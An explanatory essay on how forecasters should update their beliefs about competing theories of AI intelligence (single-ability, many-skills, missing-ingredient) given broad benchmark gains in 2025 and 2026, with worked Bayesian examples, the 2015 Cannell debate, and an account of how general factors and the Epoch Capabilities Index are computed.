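# How forecasters should update on broad AI progress when theories of AI disagree

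## Why the same progress supports opposite theories

Within a few years, artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved in programming, mathematics, scientific reasoning, image understanding and, more recently, the control of robots. Improvement in many capability areas over the same period is *broad progress*. Researchers mostly accept the test results but disagree about what they mean. Some infer that one general ability is rising, others that developers are adding separate skills one after another, and others that the systems still lack something that current training will not supply. A forecaster therefore has to decide how much the gains should change their confidence in each theory and, because the answer may differ, how much the gains should change their predictions about future systems.

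### How large the recent gains are

The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models, into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, scores 130 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150. The units are arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, at 174, five points above the previous record. That is 24 points above GPT-5, compared with the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Fable 5.2 also lies above the trend that began in late 2024, when companies added a reasoning feature to their models, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is one data point. A week later OpenAI released GPT-6.2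 Astra, which matched Fable 5.2 on the index, according to the blogger Zvi in *AI #195*.

Scores on a second broad index moved in the same direction. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra five points above GPT-6 Astra and gave it the top scores in a test of scientific research workflows and a robotics test. Scores on some single tests rose much more. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that scores rose from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 from 56.3% to 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a programming benchmark, and from 27.6% to 64.9% on RoboDojo, where a model controls a simulated two-armed robot.

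The nonprofit METR tracks AI progress by the length of task that a model can complete, measured by the time a human tester needs. On METR's original plot, that length doubled every four months. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the calculation to allow for uncertainty in the human times and found the doubling time more reliable than the task lengths. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

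METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks and also found areas where the gains were smaller. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, and METR staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues more broadly that benchmarks overstate what AI does in real work, because test designers favour tasks that a machine can mark right or wrong. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of real research task that models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than popular extrapolations implied. His criticism concerns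 the size of the gains outside the laboratory, so each theory still has to explain why scores rose in many areas together.

### Three families of theory

According to the *single-ability theory*, current training raises one underlying ability, which lifts performance on most tasks. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a well-known 2023 expression of this theory by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, described GPT-4 as an early and incomplete version of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human competence across most intellectual work. Alex Albert of Anthropic made a similar point about Fable 5.2's robotics results, writing that "robotics will fall to the bitter lesson too" (quoted in Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). The "bitter lesson" is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that general methods which exploit more computing power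 eventually beat methods built on specialist human knowledge.

The best reason for this theory is that one simple kind of learning has succeeded in many fields. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay written when deep learning had just been applied to Atari games, makes the case with evidence from both machines and brains. In one experiment it describes, neuroscientists rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes into the part of the brain that normally handles sound. That tissue developed the features of visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though less well than usual. The experiment supports a general learning method more strongly than a general ability, because the tissue learned to see only after it received visual data. The same method could still produce many separate skills that each require their own data.

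The *many-skills theory* starts from that possibility. It holds that skills are largely separate, that each must be trained for, and that current methods can keep adding them. An older, similar view in psychology is the "evolved modularity" of Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who compared the mind to a crowded zoo of specialised programs. The AI project Cyc worked from a similar premise. Its staff interviewed experts and typed in their rules of thumb, hoping that general competence would appear once the store was large enough. They entered some 30 million assertions at a cost of about $200 million.

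Few people endorse the many-skills theory by name, and one of the clearest descriptions of its modern form comes from an opponent. In a comment on *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, an essay by Zvi (2025), Thane Ruthenis quotes a passage about how companies raise benchmark scores. According to the passage, companies pay doctors and other experts billions of dollars to write questions, answers and worked reasoning for the capabilities they want to improve. They also build near-perfect copies of websites such as Amazon and Airbnb for models to practise on. This spending is the best argument for the theory, because if training on a few subjects improved all the others, companies would have little reason to buy examples for each. But the argument is only suggestive, since even a graduate with high general ability has to learn the particulars of a trade.

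Uneven performance across areas is weak evidence in the same direction. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee used Epoch's estimates from before the latest revision and found that Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Separate training priorities would produce this pattern. But the gaps are only a few points, and both models score well over ten points above GPT-5 in the areas Lee compares.

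Holders of the *missing-ingredient theory* accept that current methods can cover many tasks but think they lack something needed for problems unlike their training data. Ruthenis, who holds this theory, called rapid progress "indisputable" and said in the same comment that he was surer than ever that large language models (LLMs, systems trained on huge quantities of text) would not reach AGI. He asks the reader to imagine an enormous flowchart that maps every possible sequence of observations to the action an intelligent being would take. With unlimited computing power, the flowchart would behave exactly like a general intelligence without containing one. A flowchart small enough to build would only approximate that behaviour, and the approximation would get rapidly worse as the flowchart shrank further. Ruthenis thinks LLMs are approximations of this sort, so he infers little about how they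 work inside from a long run of good results.

His evidence in September 2025 came partly from using models for mathematics and programming, where they showed less understanding than he had expected. Those models are now several generations old, so his observation is weaker evidence about current ones. METR's results on evaluation design are a more recent example of the weakness he had in mind. Others name more specific gaps. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the same essay, pointed to continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, distinguishes skill at a task from how efficiently a system learns new skills.

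A historical argument reinforces the theory. In her 2021 paper *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Melanie Mitchell warned against treating each success as a first step on a continuous road to general intelligence, since an unexpected obstacle may lie further along. She cited the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards the moon. The argument's weakness is that it sets no threshold for what would count as progress towards general intelligence. AI has also overcome proposed obstacles quickly. In late November 2026, Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, with a computer-checkable proof. If that claim stands, missing-ingredient theorists can no longer say that what AI lacks is the ability to do hard mathematics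 in general, and they have to identify some other gap.

These families are simplifications, and they combine two separate questions: whether intelligence is one ability or many, and whether current methods are enough.

| Theory | One ability or many? | Are current methods enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Single-ability | One | Usually yes, with more training and computing power |
| Many-skills | Many | Yes, for any skill that developers train for |
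| Missing-ingredient | Either | No, for problems unlike the training data |

The sceptics in the bottom row may make the same forecast for opposite reasons, because they would disagree sharply about what intelligence is. Ruthenis writes that LLMs lack "the algorithms of a general intelligence", so he leans towards seeing intelligence as one ability. Another sceptic may think that no such algorithm exists and that human competence is a bundle of capacities, some of which text cannot teach.

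Many people also hold views that fall between these theories. The investor Paul Graham, whom Zvi quotes, noticed that AI insiders believe AGI needs several new discoveries but expect those discoveries to come, judging by the past rate. Someone with that view agrees that an ingredient is missing and still expects fast progress. Nesov thought continual learning might need only a technique, not larger models, though nobody yet knew how difficult that technique would be. The business-school professor Ethan Mollick called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", meaning that its abilities are general but have gaps in odd places. A forecaster does better to assign a probability to each theory than to pick one.

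### Realists and pluralists

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) examines how the question of whether intelligence is one ability or many affects how people interpret AI results. It describes a spectrum of views. At one end, intelligence *realists* believe that a single universal capacity exists, that science can discover it, and that systems can be ranked by how closely they approach it. At the other end, intelligence *pluralists* deny all three claims. They believe that there are many kinds of intelligent process, each tied to its own environment, and that no common measure applies to all of them.

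A formula by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which the Copenhagen paper cites as a realist definition of intelligence, makes the disagreement precise:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} w_\mu V_\mu^{\pi}$$

Here π is an agent, E is the set of all environments, V is the agent's expected performance in environment μ, and w is the weight given to that environment. The agent's intelligence, Υ, is the weighted total. A realist may dispute the weights, while a pluralist objects to adding the results, because this assumes that success in different environments can be measured as amounts of the same thing.

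One of the paper's examples is the desert ant, which finds its way home across featureless ground by tracking distance and direction. This method would fail badly in a forest, where animals navigate by landmarks. Realists say the ant and the forest animals solve the same abstract problem, planning a path under uncertainty, with different machinery. Pluralists reply that the "one problem" is a human description of two different activities. The same disagreement applies to any index that adds mathematics scores to robotics scores. Epoch AI compares its index to an IQ test and designed it to capture a broad underlying capability. That is a realist aim, but a pluralist could use the index simply as a summary of the scores.

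Realists and pluralists interpret scaling laws differently. A scaling law describes how a model's errors fall smoothly as developers make it larger and train it on more data with more computing power. Realists see smooth improvement across many tasks as a sign that larger models are converging on something universal, which is how Bubeck's group interpreted GPT-4's competence in many domains. Pluralists see the same curves as evidence that large datasets contain enough statistical patterns to cover many kinds of text, and that developers have become good at optimising for their own benchmarks.

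Realists and pluralists also disagree about sudden jumps in ability. Realists have interpreted them as new capacities that emerge when models reach a certain size. Pluralists cite Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, who argued that the scoring rule can make steady improvement look like a jump. Suppose a test awards a mark only when all five digits of an answer are right, and errors in the digits are independent. A model with 50% accuracy per digit would earn the mark about 3% of the time, and one with 90% accuracy would earn it about 59% of the time.

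Failures can also be read as support for either theory. Bubeck's group attributed GPT-4's trouble with long-term planning to missing components that further training could supply. Pluralists, as Oldenburg and colleagues present them, see such failures as signs of a basic mismatch between statistical pattern-matching and the way living things think. Later events fit the first view better, since the tasks that models can finish have kept getting longer. But a pluralist can reply that developers trained models for long tasks, and a realist can say that training has not yet addressed the remaining failures. Since both can explain either outcome afterwards, neither explanation gains support from the outcome that occurred.

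In the Copenhagen paper, Oldenburg and colleagues interpret the debate by inferring positions from how researchers build tests and read results in published work. They did not survey researchers, and they do not claim to settle which side is right. Their two poles do not match the three families neatly, because pluralism appears in both the many-skills theory and part of the missing-ingredient theory. They also conclude that the disputes are "paradigmatic, not merely empirical", which is probably true of some disputes but too pessimistic for a forecaster's purposes. Forecasters can predict whether a model will produce correct sums without deciding whether it is "really" doing arithmetic. It matters much more to their forecasts whether training the model on sums also improves its legal reasoning, which an experiment can test.

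### Prior, posterior and likelihood ratio

Probability theory describes how much a result should move someone who is unsure between explanations. A *prior* is a person's degree of belief in an explanation before seeing a piece of evidence, and a *posterior* is their degree of belief afterwards. The prior is updated to the posterior using the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under another.

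Suppose a woman comes home and finds that her hall light does not work. Either the main switch in her flat has tripped or the whole street has lost power. The switch trips often, so she thinks that explanation is three times as likely, which puts her prior for a street outage at 25%. She then tries the kitchen light, the oven and the television, and none of them work. Both explanations make that almost certain, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and her estimate stays at about 25% however many appliances she tries.

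Next she looks out of the window and sees that every house opposite is dark. If the street has lost power, she would expect this with a probability of perhaps 90%. If only her switch has tripped, the probability is perhaps 10%, because the neighbours might all be out. The likelihood ratio is 9 in favour of a power cut. Bayes' rule gives the result:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{likelihood ratio} \times \text{prior odds} = 9 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 3$$

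Odds of 3 to 1 mean a posterior of 75%, so one glance outside has moved her from 25% to 75%. Her tour of the flat hadn't changed her estimate, because the dead appliances were evidence that something was wrong but not about which of the two things it was.

The same arithmetic explains why an expected result should change forecasts little. People who expected rapid progress and people who expected slower progress could both have predicted a model about as good as GPT-5. When it disappointed some users in August 2025, the AI safety educator Rob Miles said that the launch was over-hyped but that the model was roughly on trend and so not much of an update. Zvi agreed. He and Miles were disputing the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan's claim that the idea of imminent AGI had been "effectively proven wrong". Fable 5.2 scored above trend, which may tempt people to conclude too readily that progress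 is speeding up. A single high score is more probable if progress is speeding up, but it is also fairly probable if progress is steady and individual models scatter around the trend line.

### Knowing that AI is improving and knowing why

All three theories can explain broad progress. For example, the robotics score rose from 27.6% to 64.9%. A single-ability theorist explains the rise as a by-product of a generally more capable model. A many-skills theorist takes it as a sign that Anthropic trained for robot control or something close to it. A missing-ingredient theorist can accept either account and add that a simulated robot in a public benchmark is a familiar kind of problem. None of them has to find the score surprising. The same is true of programming, physics and vision, so a longer list of improved areas does not by itself favour any of the three theories.

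Information about where the improvement came from would favour one of the theories. Anthropic gives a little in a passage that Zvi reproduces, claiming that Fable 5.2 improved even on robotics tasks for which it had never explicitly trained the model. Such improvement is more probable if abilities spill over from one area to another than if each skill needs its own training. But the claim comes from the company selling the model, and "explicitly" doesn't rule out training on closely related tasks, so it deserves only a modest likelihood ratio.

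METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, shows that explaining an acceleration in AI progress takes a lot of work beyond measuring it. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate shows an acceleration but not its cause, so METR also spent 11 weeks examining the company's research. It ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, and attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to the help that AI gives human researchers. Some of the supporting evidence is weak, because it comes from informal polls and interviews in which staff using the most capable internal model said they were about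 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Readers can therefore be fairly confident that progress accelerated, but less confident about why. Even a correct explanation would not help decide between the three theories, because AI assistants could help researchers to strengthen one general ability or to add separate skills faster.

Someone who expected AI to stall in 2026 has good reason to raise their predictions for next year, because all three theories imply that a run of broad gains makes further gains on similar tests more likely. But the theories make different predictions about tasks that nobody has trained AI to do.

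## Write down what each theory predicts before looking at the results

The theories' different predictions help a forecaster only if someone recorded them before the result came in. Afterwards, a theory's supporters may sincerely remember expecting whatever happened.

### How to write the predictions down

The work takes five steps, and a forecaster should finish all of them before opening the results.

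1. State the theory in a sentence that both its supporters and its critics would accept as fair.
2. List the added assumptions. No theory of intelligence implies a benchmark score by itself. It also takes assumptions about how much computing power developers will have, what data they will use and how much effort they will put into each area.
3. Name some outcomes that would be unlikely if the theory were true.
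4. Give each possible outcome a probability under each theory, and define the outcomes closely enough that two people would agree on which one occurred.
5. Keep some probability back for "none of these theories is right".

People tend not to write down the assumptions behind their predictions, and this causes trouble later. Suppose robotics scores stall next year. A single-ability theorist can say that the theory is fine and that developers ran short of computing power, which may be true. But if the theorist had written down that computing power would double, and it did, they can no longer use that excuse.

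A hypothetical forecaster is about to see a year's results on twelve benchmarks she chose in advance. Her figures are illustrative. She thinks the single-ability and many-skills theories are equally likely, and the missing-ingredient theory half as likely as either. She then estimates the probability under each theory that scores will rise on all twelve.

| Theory | An outcome it makes unlikely | Prior | Probability that all twelve scores rise |
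|---|---|---|---|
| Single-ability | Big gains in areas that developers trained for and none elsewhere | 0.40 | 0.8 |
| Many-skills | Big gains in areas with no related training | 0.40 | 0.6 |
| Missing-ingredient | Strong results on problems unlike the training data | 0.20 | 0.4 |

In the last column, she puts the probability at 0.8 if one ability lies behind most tasks, because a better model should then do better almost everywhere. If skills are separate, scores will rise on all twelve benchmarks only if developers have worked on all twelve areas, which is likely in a well-funded industry but less certain. If the missing-ingredient theory is right, scores should stall on unfamiliar problems, and she suspects that one or two of her benchmarks contain them.

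The likelihood ratio between the first two theories is 0.8 divided by 0.6, or about 1.3, and between the first and the third it is 2. These ratios are small, so a rise on all twelve would lift the probability of the single-ability theory only from 0.40 to 0.50.

She should also work out what happens if the scores do not all rise. The probabilities of that are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the same arithmetic would cut the single-ability theory to 0.22 and raise the missing-ingredient theory from 0.20 to 0.33. Before the results arrive, she thinks that a rise on all twelve has a probability of 0.64, which is the average of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 weighted by her priors. Her two possible posteriors for the single-ability theory, weighted in the same way, average out to the figure she started with:

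$$0.64 \times 0.50 + 0.36 \times 0.22 \approx 0.40$$

For any theory, if one possible result would raise a forecaster's confidence in it, some other possible result must lower it. If scores can only rise or stay flat, a supporter who says that both outcomes would confirm a theory has made an arithmetical mistake.

A theory that fits every outcome equally well gains no support from any of them. In the example, such a theory would put the probability of a rise at 0.64, the same as the forecaster's own estimate, so neither result would change her confidence in it. It could still end up more probable than a rival that gave the actual result a lower probability, but only because her confidence in the rival had fallen.

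The three priors add up to 1, which leaves no room for a theory that nobody has thought of. The simplest remedy is to reserve some probability for unknown theories, say 10%, and divide the rest among the three in proportion to their priors. The forecaster's probability for the single-ability theory would then be 0.36. The reserve is hard to update because nobody knows how probable a result is under an unknown theory, but she can notice when a result is improbable under all the theories she has. If a result had a probability of 0.05 under each of the three, and she guessed 0.3 under an unknown theory, the reserve would grow from 10% to 40%, and she should start looking for a fourth theory. A rise on all twelve benchmarks is much less surprising than that, so the rest of the example leaves the reserve out.

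### Results that the theorist already knew

Most theories of AI come from people who had already seen the models, or who changed their minds after seeing them. Philosophers distinguish between predicting a result and *accommodating* it, which means building or adjusting a theory to fit a result already known. The theory may fit the result equally well either way, so it is not obvious why the order should matter.

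Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober offered an explanation in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004). They imagine two scientists, Penny Predictor, who builds a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, and Annie Accommodator, who builds hers to fit all the data. Annie may have overfitted. A curve with enough bends will pass through every point on a graph, including those displaced by measurement error, and will then miss the next point badly. Penny's success suggests that she avoided this, because fitting the errors in the first part of the data would not have helped her predict the rest.

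On this account, prediction has no special merit of its own. If Annie can show that she balanced fit against simplicity, her theory may deserve as much trust as Penny's. One standard way of striking the balance, which Hitchcock and Sober use, is a criterion devised by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike:

$$\text{score} = \ln L - k$$

L is the probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the theory, and k is the number of parts the theorist could adjust. An extra adjustable part is worth having only if it makes the data at least 2.7 times as probable.

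Theories of AI have adjustable parts too, though nobody can count them as exactly. If a many-skills theorist explains each improved benchmark by saying the developer must have trained for it, without separate evidence of the training, that adds one adjustable part to the theory per benchmark. A single-ability theorist does the same by blaming every poor score on the *harness*, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test.

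Some results raise a further puzzle because everyone knew them before anyone worked out that the theory implied them. Clark Glymour described this "problem of old evidence" in *Theory and Evidence* (1980). Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory could account for. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity gives the right figure, and physicists regarded this as strong support. But they were already certain of the evidence E, so its probability was 1, and it was also 1 given the theory T. Bayes' rule then gives

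$$P(T \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid T)\,P(T)}{P(E)} = P(T)$$

Taken literally, Mercury's orbit gave them no reason to believe Einstein.

Colin Howson replied that we should ask what probability a person would have given the result if they had not known it. Daniel Garber argued instead that physicists did learn something new in 1915, namely that the theory implied the old result. Howson's method is closer to what a forecaster needs, but it is hard to apply to AI. Someone who did not know that language models can write programs would lack so much other knowledge that they might never have heard of the theory being tested.

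A workable compromise is to use what supporters expected when they last stated the theory without knowing the result. If no such statement exists, the forecaster can explain the theory to someone who has not seen the result and ask that person for a probability. If supporters reshaped the theory to fit the result, the likelihood ratio should stay close to 1. The forecaster must also check that the result has not already influenced her prior. In the running example, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20 are the beliefs she held before she saw the year's scores. If she had chosen them after reading that a robotics score had more than doubled, she would count that news twice when she updated on it.

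### Jacob Cannell's universal learner

An online argument from 2015 shows how easily capable people break these rules. In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Jacob Cannell contrasted his own hypothesis with evolved modularity, the view that the mind's specialised programs are largely innate. He proposed that the genome supplies a general learning method, a reward system, a rough layout and a few simple circuits, and that the brain learns the rest.

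Cannell rightly began by asking what would distinguish the two hypotheses. He answered that a universal learner should be able to reorganise itself across many regions to solve a new problem, while a modular brain could only tune the circuits that evolution had given it. He then cited the rewired ferrets and a study of blind people who navigate by echoes, using parts of the brain that normally handle vision. Both fit his hypothesis well, but he already knew about them when he chose the test.

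Cannell was less definite about what would count against his hypothesis. He wrote that a task brains cannot learn would not count, because they might lack the capacity, and that a common bias in human thinking would not count either, because people might have learned it. Commenters asked why the same regions do the same jobs in almost everyone, and why a newborn horse can walk within hours. Cannell replied that functions settle wherever the wiring is most efficient, and that the brainstem holds some innate circuits for movement. Those answers may be correct, but he had already said that there was always room for some innate structure, so the hypothesis needs a limit on how much. He put the learned share of the adult mind at 99.999%, and one commenter asked whether a lower figure would prove him wrong. That was a good question, because the figure tests the hypothesis only if a lower one would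 count against it.

The argument became heated over deep learning, whose rapid success Cannell had cited as indirect support for his theory. One critic accused him of misrepresenting that success, pointing out that engineers tuned each network to its task and used different designs for images and sound. The critic argued that evolution might well have specialised the parts of the brain too. Another doubted that brains use anything like backpropagation, the procedure by which neural networks adjust their connections, and noted that the networks needed far more examples than people do. Cannell answered that he had never claimed that the brain works by deep learning, only that deep learning showed how a simple learning method could produce circuits as complicated as those in the cortex.

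Much of this confusion came from treating two claims as one. The brain claim is that human abilities come mostly from general learning, and the AI claim is that simple learning methods, given enough data and computing power, can lead to AGI. A successful neural network is direct evidence for the AI claim. It supports the brain claim only by showing that such a method can work, and evolution may have used a different one, just as engineers built aircraft that fly without flapping their wings. The likelihood ratio for the brain claim should therefore be much closer to 1.

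Opinion has since moved a long way towards neural networks as the route to AGI. Barnett (2020) asked on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?*, and 274 forecasters put the probability at 95%. This is only a forecast, and it has no bearing on how the cortex works. It also does little to settle which of the three theories of AI is right, since a missing ingredient might turn out to be an addition to deep learning.

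Cannell also challenged his critic to make specific predictions about deep learning for the next five years, and said he expected to win any bets. They never agreed on a list of outcomes with probabilities, but the critic did predict that progress over the next five to ten years would come from building better vision networks and better language networks separately, because hard problems would need specialised designs. That prediction now looks wrong, because the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced for translation in 2017, was working well on images by 2020 and is now standard for both vision and language. Cannell deserves some credit for this on his claim about AI. But he also expected innovations in architecture to be minor compared with data and computing power, and it is unclear whether the transformer fits that prediction because nobody had agreed on what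 would count as minor.

A better test arose by accident in the comments. A sceptic pointed out that no neural network had efficiently learned the parity function from examples. This function is 1 if a string of bits contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. The sceptic saw no reason to think that more computing power would help. Google DeepMind then reported that it had trained a network to solve parity, using a special gating mechanism, and the sceptic said they now thought neural networks were more general than they had believed. This is how the procedure should work. The sceptic had named in advance an outcome that was unlikely on their view, and they updated when it happened. Cannell deserves less credit for the result, because he had responded to the challenge by doubting that untaught humans could learn parity either.

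Another exchange shows why forecasters should record when they make a prediction. The critic who had accused Cannell of misrepresenting deep learning asked why parrots are better than cats at language tasks when cats have much larger brains. Cannell offered to bet that parrots have more neurons in the part of the brain that corresponds to the cortex. In the same comment, he quoted research showing that parrots and songbirds pack neurons there two to eight times as densely as primates do. The critic found this persuasive, but readers can't tell whether Cannell made his prediction before or after finding the research.

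The 2015 essay gives no dates. Cannell wrote that AGI "could be surprisingly close", which no later event could contradict. In the comments he estimated a cost, but it depended heavily on his added assumptions. He guessed that researchers would have to train about a million trial minds for ten years each, and that running one mind would take ten graphics processors (GPUs), each costing $1,000 a year. That comes to 100 million GPU-years, or $100 billion. Elsewhere in the thread he put one brain at roughly 1,000 GPUs, which would raise the total to $10 trillion. If someone had spent $100 billion and failed, Cannell could have kept his hypothesis and blamed the hardware estimate.

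In 2022 he made a more specific forecast by extrapolating the growth in computing power used for training. He estimated a probability of about 75% that AGI would arrive by 2032, and expected AI to match human intelligence between 2026 and 2032. That period has only just begun, so the forecast is still open. He also used the model to predict that AI would match the intelligence of ravens between 2016 and 2024, but nobody can judge that prediction without an agreed test.

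### Gary Marcus and Eric Drexler

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that AI needs *neurosymbolic* systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he cited language models that improve their answers by writing and running code as evidence for this view. His case is reasonable because he had publicly recommended building hybrids years earlier, and the software that runs the code is a symbolic system.

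His opponents could have expected the same development, though. Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun had argued that neural networks can learn to handle symbols without a built-in symbolic component, and a network that has learned to write programs fits that view too. The success of tool use therefore favours Marcus by a likelihood ratio only a little above 1. To claim much credit, he would need to point to an outcome that his theory made unlikely and theirs did not, and that failed to occur. Excellent mathematical reasoning without tools is an obvious candidate, but within days of his essay, OpenAI reported a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad from a model working without tools. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano had recorded probabilities for an AI gold medal years before, as part of a bet. The Olympiad result favours Marcus's opponents.

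Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) described a future with many AI services, each built for a limited task, which together could do whatever a single superintelligent agent might do. His picture had much in common with the many-skills theory. Then general models appeared that could each write, translate, program and answer medical questions. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, who had posed the Metaculus question, proposed a revision in which AI would still reach people as a range of services, but developers would adapt these from one large general model instead of building each one separately.

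Barnett's revision is a good example of how to change a theory, because he identified the part that had failed. Drexler's original theory should lose probability for that failure. The revised theory should gain none from the success of general models, since Barnett wrote it to accommodate that success. It could gain support if developers continue to adapt general models even for jobs where training a specialised system from scratch would be cheap.

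## Measure the breadth of the gains and avoid counting them twice

The forecaster in the example chose twelve benchmarks and asked whether all twelve scores would rise. If she had treated each rise as separate evidence and updated twelve times, she would have become almost certain of the single-ability theory. To see why that would be a mistake, she needs to know how closely the scores move together. Psychologists have studied the same question in people for more than a century, and several researchers have now applied their methods to AI models.

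### From a table of scores to a general factor

Researchers start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. From each score they subtract the benchmark's average, then divide by its standard deviation, so that easy and hard tests carry equal weight. They then calculate the correlation between every pair of columns. A correlation of 1 means that scores on two tests rise and fall in exact proportion across the models, and a correlation of 0 means that the scores have no linear relationship. If every pair correlates positively, psychologists call the pattern a *positive manifold*.

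The next step is to find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from one model to another, known as the first principal component. Suppose that scores in mathematics and programming have a correlation of 0.9, and that each has a correlation of 0.7 with scores in law (these figures are invented). The weights that spread the models out most are 0.59 for mathematics, 0.59 for programming and 0.54 for law. In symbols, the researcher solves

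$$R\,w = \lambda w, \qquad \text{share of variation} = \frac{\lambda}{K}$$

where R is the table of correlations, w is the list of weights, K is the number of tests, and λ, the eigenvalue, measures how much variation the component captures. The largest λ in this case is 2.54 out of a possible 3, so a single number per model captures 85% of the variation in three tests. If the tests had been unrelated, each component would have captured a third. The researcher then repeats the search on the variation that remains, and finds a component that contrasts law with the other two subjects and captures 12%.

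Parallel analysis is a common way to decide how many components to keep. It generates random tables of the same size as the original and keeps only the components whose eigenvalues are larger than chance would produce.

*Factor analysis* is closely related to this procedure, but it separates the variation that tests share from the variation peculiar to each one, such as the effect of a confusing instruction or a wrong answer key. Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that principal components in effect assume the peculiar part is zero. Principal components give percentages of all the variation, while factor analysis gives percentages of the shared part, so the two are not comparable. With either method, the *general factor* is the single dimension that accounts for most of the variation in scores.

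A general factor exists when systems that are better at one task tend to be better at others, regardless of how many tasks they can do. Suppose ten companies each sell a household robot that can do fifty jobs. If the robot that irons best is no more likely than the others to cook well, the robots have many abilities but no general factor. If each robot could do only three jobs and the same one came top in all three, there would be a strong general factor despite the few abilities. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) argues that "general" often refers to the number of abilities in discussions of artificial general intelligence, whereas psychologists use it to refer to the correlation between abilities. Broad progress differs from both because it concerns change over time. Every robot could improve at every job next year without changing which robot is best at each job.

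Krakauer also distinguishes the general factor, which is a statistical regularity, from the claim that a single capacity inside the test-takers causes it. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 how the regularity could arise without such a capacity. If each test draws on a random selection from thousands of small, unrelated skills, two tests will correlate because they share some of those skills. When each test uses a fraction p of the skills, the correlation will be about p. Tests that each used 79% of the skills would have correlations of about 0.79, the average correlation in one recent study of AI models.

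A many-skills theorist can therefore accept a strong general factor. But 79% is a high share for one factor to explain across tests as different as long-document retrieval and scientific programming, so the theorist probably has to assume that something else, such as spending, raises the separate skills together. A strong general factor is somewhat more probable if one ability underlies most tasks than if many separate skills do.

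### How Epoch puts many tests on one scale

Principal component analysis needs a fairly complete table, and most AI benchmark tables have many gaps because developers stop running a test once models score close to 100%, and few people run the hardest new tests on old models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, presents a method that works despite these gaps. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this method.

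They give each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, measured on the same scale. Each benchmark also has a slope, α, which sets how quickly scores climb as capability increases. The predicted score is

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(C - D)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function σ is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, two units above 88%, and one unit below 27%. Far above or below the difficulty, the curve is almost flat, so the benchmark can't separate good models from very good ones or bad models from very bad ones.

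A computer sets every capability and difficulty to 0 and every slope to 1, then adjusts them together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that have scores on benchmarks from both sets. The 2025 version used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

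The scores alone do not determine the scale. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The public index is a shifted and stretched version of this scale.

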